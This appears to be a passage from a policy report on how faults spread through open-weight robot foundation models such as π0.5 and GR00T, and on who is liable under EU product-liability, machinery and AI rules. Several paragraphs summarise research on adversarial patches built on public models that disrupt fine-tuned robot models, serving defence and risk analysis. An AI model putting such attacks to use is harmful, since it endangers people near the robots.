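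Ash differs from π0.5 in more than size. In nine tasks in simulated homes, one version of Ash succeeded in 30.8% of attempts, compared with 20.5% for π0.5. Multiverse Computing attributes most of the gain to training data, so Ash may have lost some of π0.5's faults. Those faults can't be identified from these scores, because the test was too hard for both models. If both made the same attempts, they must have failed together on at least 48.7% of them, however different their faults were.

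Chip makers also adapt π0.5. Qualcomm's version stores the backbone's weights in 4 bits each, and those of the vision encoder and action head in 8 bits each. Intel's *OpenVINO™ Optimization of Robotics VLA Model Pi0.5* explains how to compress the model for Intel's software, and AMD's *pi0.5* is a version for AMD chips. These conversions are meant to preserve the model's behaviour, so they will probably preserve most of its faults too. Two robots with different brands of chip can therefore still run versions of the same model.

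### How openness can spread a fault

Open weights attract small makers because they are cheap to adapt. For fine-tuning GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA recommends at least one graphics chip with 40 gigabytes of memory. It used 402 demonstrations to make ApplePnP V1, which controls a Unitree G1 humanoid as it moves an apple. Makers that could never afford to train a foundation model can afford to adapt one, and their robots then share that model with many others.

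Wang and colleagues warn that open weights also help attackers, because an adversarial patch made on the public model can work against fine-tuned versions whose weights the attackers have never seen.

Nobody can force users of openly released weights to update them. NVIDIA releases the GR00T code without a warranty and leaves users to move from N1.6 to N1.7 themselves. In May 2026, weeks after N1.7 came out, people were still downloading N1.5, two versions older. Some specialised models are also built on older versions. For example, NVIDIA built *GR00T-H*, a research model for surgical robots, on N1.6. A correction to N1.7 would not fix the older versions or the models already built on them.

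### How openness can reduce shared errors

A robot maker with the weights can change any part of the model. If it finds the glass-door fault, it can retrain the vision encoder or replace the whole backbone. A customer of a hosted model may only be able to add training data, which might not correct the fault.

Open weights also let outsiders find faults and develop remedies. For example, Wang and colleagues' defence against patches needs the model's internal visual features, so they could not have built it for a service that returned only movements. Much of the evidence about weaknesses that robot models share comes from open models for the same reason.

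This scrutiny has limits. LeRobot notes that Physical Intelligence did not release some parts of π0.5, including the part that divides a task into steps, so outsiders can't test the whole system. Outsiders who find a fault may also be unable to correct the official version. During GR00T N1.7's early-access period, NVIDIA accepted problem reports but no code changes from outside.

Open components make it easier for new suppliers to compete, but a new supplier doesn't always add a new lineage. DeepCybo built PhysBrain 1.5 on Qwen3-VL, and GR00T N1.7's backbone also has the Qwen3-VL architecture. Multiverse Computing started from π0.5. If its customers would otherwise have used π0.5 itself, the number of suppliers has grown but the concentration index H, calculated by lineage, has stayed the same.

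NVIDIA has added GR00T 1.7 to the LeRobot library, which already included π0.5 and SmolVLA. Robot makers can now compare these models more easily before choosing one. But an error in the library's code, such as in how it prepares camera images, could affect robots that run unrelated models.

### How much of the base survives fine-tuning?

A common base matters less if each maker's fine-tuning changes it substantially, but several published versions leave most of it unchanged. *GR00T N1.7: SO-101 fine-tune on MolmoAct2 community data* describes a version for a desktop arm in which the trained weights were equal in number to only 1.73% of the model's total, all in the action head. The developer ashley77 had 388,000 recordings to learn from but trained only 99.9 million of SmolVLA's 450 million weights and left the backbone unchanged. A large dataset therefore doesn't guarantee that a maker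 has changed how its robot interprets images.

An improvement in a robot's performance can be misleading, because fine-tuning may leave faults in the model's backbone. According to andrewc76, GR00T N1.7 succeeds about 0% of the time on the Unitree G1 without fine-tuning. After training that changed only the action parts, it picked up an apple, walked and put the apple on a plate in 7 of 10 simulated attempts. The backbone was frozen during this training, so it kept any faults it started with.

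Evidence on deliberate attacks supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues made seven kinds of patch using only one group of simulated tasks. With any of these patches in view, OpenVLA succeeded in at most 10% of attempts at tasks from the other three groups. But all these tasks are similar and use the same simulated arm, so a maker with a very different robot might change the model more. Pang and colleagues' results for heavily retrained models suggest that fine-tuning can still create diversity if it changes the part of the model with the fault.

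Suppose a fault in the base model has a 70% chance of surviving each maker's fine-tuning, independently of the others. The chance that two makers both keep the fault is then 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, compared with 100% if both run the base model unchanged. But if both follow the same published recipe, and the recipe alone determines whether the fault survives, either both keep it or neither does, so the chance that both keep it rises to 70%.

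Even makers that use the same training recipe and data won't get identical models. NVIDIA tells users to expect results to vary by 5–6% between training runs, because the software randomly alters the training images. Only a scene-by-scene comparison could show whether models derived from the base model still fail where it does.

### The same fault under three arrangements

If a supplier's backbone has the glass-door fault, the consequences depend partly on how the supplier distributes the model. Physical Intelligence offers hosted models through an API, and Google DeepMind offers its movement models only to selected partners.

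| | Hosted model | Open weights that each maker fine-tunes | Closed weights licensed to a few makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose robots are exposed? | Those of the supplier's customers | Those of any maker that uses the weights, including makers unknown to the supplier | Those of the licensed makers |
| Who can discover the fault? | The supplier, or customers who notice how their robots behave | Anyone who tests the model | The supplier, its partners and any testers they admit |
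| Who can correct it? | The supplier | The supplier, or any maker in its own copy | The supplier, and partners if their licence allows it |
| Who learns of the correction? | Every customer, if the supplier tells them | Makers that follow the supplier's announcements | Every licensed maker, but perhaps not the public |

In all three cases, fine-tuning may have removed the fault from some robots. It also makes the fault harder to correct, because releasing a new base model doesn't repair the models that makers have already fine-tuned from the old one. Someone has to repeat the fine-tuning and test the result. A hosting supplier could do this for every customer, since it already stores their data, but with open weights each maker has to do it separately.

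Closed licensing limits the number of robots exposed to this fault. Makers without a license have to get a model elsewhere, and that model will have faults of its own. If they all choose the same alternative, their robots will share its faults instead.

An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off between early discovery and slow updates. Suppose 10,000 robots have the fault. With a hosted model, the supplier takes 200 days to notice it and another 10 to correct every robot, for a total of 2.1 million robot-days of exposure. With open weights, an outside researcher finds the fault after 50 days and a correction comes out 30 days later, but only half of the robots ever receive it. The total is 800,000 robot-days when the correction comes out and grows by 5,000 a day after that, so it passes the hosted model's total about eleven months after the start.

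The result would change if the hosting supplier found the fault first, which it might well do if it collected failure reports from all its customers. Open weights probably increase the number of robots that can have a given fault and the number of people who can find it. Whether they reduce total harm depends largely on how quickly corrections reach the fine-tuned versions, so it matters whether anyone knows where those versions are.

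### Tracing a robot's base model

Hugging Face's model tree is the closest thing to a record of which models were built from which. For each model, it can list the base model and count the published descendants. It depends mainly on information from uploaders, who don't always supply it. For instance, the Hugging Face page with a copy of NVIDIA's repository introduction carries a warning that this information is empty or missing. The tree also traces only models, so it can't show which robots a company has sold with a particular model.

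A tree that traces models by their weights may not show what a model inherited in other ways, such as through its training data. andrewc76 trained the Unitree G1 version on demonstrations performed by a fine-tuned GR00T N1.6. The tree correctly records N1.7 as the source of the weights, but the new model may also have picked up some of N1.6's behavior from the demonstrations.

Licences also leave some record of where a model came from. NVIDIA's agreement required andrewc76 to include a copy of its terms and the notice "Built on NVIDIA Cosmos" when publishing the Unitree G1 version. Users also have to share their contact details to download the model, a condition andrewc76 copied from NVIDIA's page for the backbone. A supplier could use these details to warn people about a fault, but the warning would reach those who downloaded the model, not necessarily the robots' owners.

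Each OpenRAL model package includes a manifest, a file that describes the model. By default, the program that loads the package uses the manifest to block noncommercial GR00T versions from running in commercial deployments. A similar check could block a base version with a known fault and its descendants, provided every descendant's manifest accurately recorded the base version.

Without reliable records, an investigator with access to the robot's weights could compare them with those of the suspected base model. Frozen parts should match exactly unless someone has compressed or converted them. An investigator who has only the robot could test it with an adversarial patch made for the suspected base. If the patch disrupts the robot far more than a random patch does, the two models are probably related, but they may be related even if it doesn't, as OpenVLA and CronusVLA probably are.

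## Who is liable in the EU when a supplier's model is defective?

People injured by a robot in the EU may soon be able to claim compensation from the supplier of the robot's model as well as from the robot maker, so they will have a reason to find out which model it runs. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Older robots stay under the 1985 directive it replaces. Two other EU laws, the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, deal mainly with safety rather than compensation.

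Suppose that in 2027, canteen robots of three brands mistake full jugs of hot water for empty ones, turn them over and scald people. All three brands use the same model from a US supplier, and the fault is in that model.

| Brand | How it gets the model | Where people are injured |
|---|---|---|
| A | Through the supplier's cloud service | Hungary |
| B | Under a paid licence, but B left out a weight check that the supplier had recommended | Lithuania |
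| C | By fine-tuning weights that the supplier released free of charge | Croatia |

### Who has to pay?

Injured people have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Software counts as a product, and a model built into a robot counts as a component. A's hosted model is also a component, because the definition includes digital services that the robot needs to perform one of its functions.

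Each robot maker is liable for its whole robot, including a defective model it chose to build in. The supplier is also liable if a defect in its model made the robot defective. Someone with €90,000 of damage can claim the full amount from either company. Because the supplier is outside the EU, its authorised representative and the importer of the model are liable too. It is less clear who the importer is when a robot maker downloads weights from a US website.

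Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive, so the canteen's operator can't use it to recover the cost of closing for a week. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to private property or data.

### Proving that the model was at fault

A court must presume that a product was defective if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. A robot pouring hot water over a bystander would probably count as an obvious malfunction. The court must also presume that the defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. The defendant can try to rebut either presumption.

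These rules help more against the robot maker than against the supplier, because a claim against the supplier has to link the accident to the model. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it.

Accidents with other brands would be strong evidence. Suppose a court that knows only about A's accident thinks there is a 30% chance that the model was at fault and a 70% chance that A's own design was. If the model was at fault, B's robot had a 50% chance of making the same mistake, and otherwise only a 1% chance. Once the court learns that B's robot did make it, the probability that the model was at fault rises to

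(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.01) = 0.96.

The result would be lower if that jug was hard for any camera-based robot to recognise.

The claimant first has to find out about the other accidents. Anyone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. A may have records only of its own robots, while the supplier may have reports from several brands, so suing the supplier could be the best way to find out. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. If the supplier fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

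In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that if pacemakers in one production series have a potential defect, a court can treat every pacemaker in that series as defective without examining the individual device. It is uncertain whether this reasoning extends to robots, let alone to robots from different brands that share a base model.

### The supplier's defences

A component manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the product's defect is attributable to the design of the product or to the product maker's instructions. The supplier could respond to claims from the people scalded by B's robot by arguing that the weight check would have prevented the accident. This argument is weaker if A's and C's robots, which have different designs, made the same mistake. The supplier's liability doesn't shrink merely because another company's failure contributed to the damage. The same rule applies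 if an attacker exploits a defect, for instance with an adversarial patch.

The supplier could also argue that nobody could have discovered the fault, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The test is objective, so a supplier that never looked for the fault can't use this defence if existing methods would have revealed it. The relevant period includes the time when the product remained under the manufacturer's control, so the defence is harder to use once early accidents have exposed the fault. Member states can restrict or exclude the defence under certain conditions, so it may be unavailable in some countries.

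A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the cause was software within its control, including an update or the lack of an update needed for safety. If the supplier replaced A's hosted model in 2028 and the new version introduced the jug fault, A couldn't escape liability by pointing to the original model's good record. Releasing a better version does not by itself make the old one defective, but courts must take recalls and other safety measures into account.

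C's fine-tuning complicates its case. Under the directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then markets it counts as its manufacturer. The supplier might argue that C became the manufacturer of the modified model and introduced the fault. If C froze the backbone and the fault lies there, comparing C's weights with the original would help refute this.

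### Does free software count?

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A student who publishes a fine-tuned model as a hobby would probably be exempt. But a product can be supplied commercially at no charge, so the supplier isn't exempt just because C paid nothing for the weights. A court might consider whether the supplier released them to sell chips, cloud services or support. It would also have to decide whether the model's licence makes it free and open-source.

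C is liable for its robot in either case. If the exemption applies to the supplier, people harmed by the robot have one fewer company to claim compensation from, which matters if C goes bankrupt.

### What a contract can change

No contract can limit what a company owes an injured person under the directive, but contracts can affect how the companies divide the cost afterwards. Under national law, a company that has paid compensation can seek reimbursement from others liable for the same damage.

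The only waiver the directive expressly allows is a robot maker's agreement not to seek reimbursement from a micro or small software company. The size limit takes linked companies into account, so a small subsidiary of a large group may not qualify. The directive does not settle how far a large supplier can limit reimbursement by contract, so this depends on national law.

Suppose three brands of robot each injure ten people, with €100,000 of damage per person, and each maker's contract with the supplier caps its total reimbursement at €50,000. If the victims claim from the robot makers and the courts uphold the caps, each maker pays €1 million and recovers €50,000. The supplier bears €150,000 of the €3 million total, or 5%, although its model caused all the accidents. The caps don't stop victims from claiming the full amount directly from the supplier, but victims may not do so if the robot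 makers are solvent and easier to identify. The supplier then has less financial reason to look for faults that its customers share.

### National laws and disputes over the directive

Member states have to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. By August only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so, according to LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025), which has since been updated. Eight other countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, had published bills. An undated *PLD implementation tracker* mentions an unanswered parliamentary question about when the French government would present its bill. In a country without a national law, an injured person generally can't sue a company under the directive alone.

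The directive aims for uniform rules, but LexBlog reports that national differences are emerging, for instance over non-material damage such as pain and suffering. The directive covers this damage only as far as national law allows compensation for it, so people with identical burns in Hungary and Croatia could receive different amounts.

The rules on evidence are the most disputed. In 2023 the legal scholar Philipp Hacker called the European Commission's original liability proposals "half-hearted" because they relied mainly on disclosure and narrow presumptions. The European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has the opposite concern. According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive*, the Forum wants the Commission to clarify the presumptions, and participants at a March 2026 meeting warned that inconsistent national laws could increase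 litigation.

The disclosure rules may matter more than the presumptions when several brands share a fault. A presumption can help one claimant win, but disclosure could reveal that other brands' robots have made the same mistake.

Politicians also disagree about whether this directive is enough. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including claims by companies such as the canteen operator. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that EU lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back.

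### Is a robot model a safety component?

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It makes the manufacturer responsible for assessing a machine's risks and meeting safety requirements before selling it. The manufacturer is the company that makes the machine, or has it made, and markets it under its own name, so A, B and C are the manufacturers in the canteen example. A machine that lacks only the software for its intended use still counts as machinery, so a company can't avoid the rules by selling a robot without its software.

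The supplier has a manufacturer's duties only if its model is itself a product under the regulation, for instance a safety component. A safety component can be software, but it has to be designed or intended for a safety function and sold separately. The machine must also be able to work without it or with an ordinary component in its place. A general robot model probably doesn't qualify, because it is meant for tasks such as clearing tables and the robot can't work without it.

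The answer would be different for software with a dedicated safety function:

| What the supplier or maker provides | Safety component? | Is an outside assessment necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| A general model that moves the robot | Probably not | Not because of the model |
| A learned system that detects people and stops the robot, sold separately | Yes | Yes, if its behaviour is "self-evolving" |
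| The same system, sold only as part of the robot | No, because it isn't sold separately | Yes, for that system alone, if its behaviour is "self-evolving" |

The last two cases require an independent assessor, called a notified body. Manufacturers may assess most other machinery themselves.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025), a compliance company, asks whether the term covers only systems that keep learning after sale or also those whose weights stay fixed after training. Most deployed models have fixed weights and would be exempt under the narrower reading. The regulation's risk assessment rules offer some support for that reading, because they refer to hazards from a machine's intended evolution over its lifetime.

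Outside assessment could reveal some shared faults before robots go on sale. Notified bodies have to share relevant information about negative results with other bodies that assess similar machines. If one rejected A's person-detection system, the bodies assessing B and C should hear about it. But this wouldn't help with the jug, because the general model doesn't need outside assessment.

### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

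The AI Act places its main safety duties on "high-risk" systems. For AI in products, those duties were due to apply from August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028 and removed machinery from the products to which most of the duties apply directly. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German occupational-safety commission KAN, says that this change came at short notice and was contentious for a long time.

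The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on risk management, data quality, quality control, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that harmonised standards for AI in machinery are not yet available, but that the regulation's existing safety requirements apply in full.

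The canteen robots' general model may not be subject to the new requirements either. Under the AI Act, a component counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, so this model probably qualifies even though it isn't a safety component under the Machinery Regulation. But AI in a product is high-risk only if the law also requires outside assessment of the product on safety grounds, and a canteen robot might not need that assessment. It is less clear whether the requirements apply if the robot also contains a person-detection system that does need outside assessment.

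The list of rules that the Commission must reflect omits Article 25, which covers the supply chain. Article 25 requires the supplier of a model and the company that builds it into a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and technical access the builder needs. If a company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell the company about known limitations and failure modes, unless the provider had clearly ruled out such use. These duties could apply to a surgical robot, because medical devices remain in the group of products that the AI Act covers more fully. A supplier might therefore owe the maker of a surgical robot information that it doesn't owe the maker of a canteen robot.

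The AI Act also has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which apply to the model itself rather than to the finished robot. A supplier of such a model must keep up-to-date documentation, including the model's limitations, for companies that build on it. Many open-source models are exempt from this duty. Suppliers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

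It is doubtful whether a robot movement model counts as general-purpose. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat the ability to generate language, images or video as one indication that a model is general-purpose, so a planning model that writes instructions would fit better than one that outputs only movements. Even if the AI Office oversees the supplier's general-purpose model, national authorities will generally oversee the robots that use it.

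### Does anyone have to warn the other makers?

If A concludes that its robot is unsafe and breaches the Machinery Regulation, it must correct the fault and immediately inform the authorities in every country where it sold the robot. It doesn't have to tell B or C. If the supplier's model isn't a product under the regulation, the supplier has no such duty to correct the fault or inform the authorities.

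The other reporting rules have similar limits:

| Rules | Who reports | Would they connect the three brands? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act incident reporting, due in the machinery rules by August 2028 | Makers of robots with high-risk AI | Only if an authority notices the common model |
| General Product Safety Regulation | Makers of consumer products that cause serious accidents | The same, and robots sold only to canteens may not count |
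| Systemic-risk rules in the AI Act | Suppliers of the most capable general-purpose models | Possibly, if the robot makers tell the supplier about the accidents |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products, including commercial software | Possibly, but only for security problems |

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to requiring suppliers to warn every robot maker. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, and a full notification within 72 hours (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). They must also inform affected users, who could include robot makers if the manufacturer is a model supplier. An attack with an adversarial patch might trigger these duties, but a model that misreads an ordinary jug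 without any attack would not.

Authorities share information about unsafe machines product by product. If Hungary's authority finds that A's robot breaches the rules and that the problem extends beyond Hungary, it must inform the Commission and the other member states. A then has to correct its robots throughout the EU. The procedure does not require the authority to look for other brands' robots built on the same model.

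Serious cases can also lead to an alert in Safety Gate, the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products. A public alert identifies a product by details such as its brand and model number, so three similar alerts about robots that spill hot water wouldn't necessarily show that the robots share a foundation model.

The Machinery Regulation addresses one kind of shared cause, a faulty technical standard or specification. If a maker fails to correct its robot and an authority restricts or recalls it, the authority must report whether the breach stems from the product itself or from shortcomings in a standard or specification. A faulty standard can then be reviewed, which protects every company that follows it. The regulation has no equivalent category for a faulty component that several companies use.

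Records may not reveal the connection either. Companies must keep details of their suppliers and business customers for ten years, but only for products that the Machinery Regulation covers. A general model probably isn't one, so this rule doesn't require B to record where it got its model. But when a machine meets the requirements and is still dangerous, the member state must give the Commission and the other member states the available details of its supply chain, and an authority could include the model supplier in them.

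The Commission also collects accident data from member states, including Safety Gate reports, to decide which kinds of machinery need stricter assessment. Member states submit this data only every five years, and the Commission uses it to compare categories of machines rather than to trace a common fault. Court judgments are another possible source, since the Product Liability Directive requires a public database of final decisions by higher courts. Those decisions could come years after the accidents, and the database wouldn't include settlements.

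The Commission could use the requirements due by August 2028 to close part of this gap. It could require robot makers to name the base model and its version in every serious incident report. An authority investigating A's robot could then search for the same model in reports about B's and C's robots, and ask the supplier which other companies use it. This would work only if the reporting duty covered general robot models as well as dedicated safety systems.
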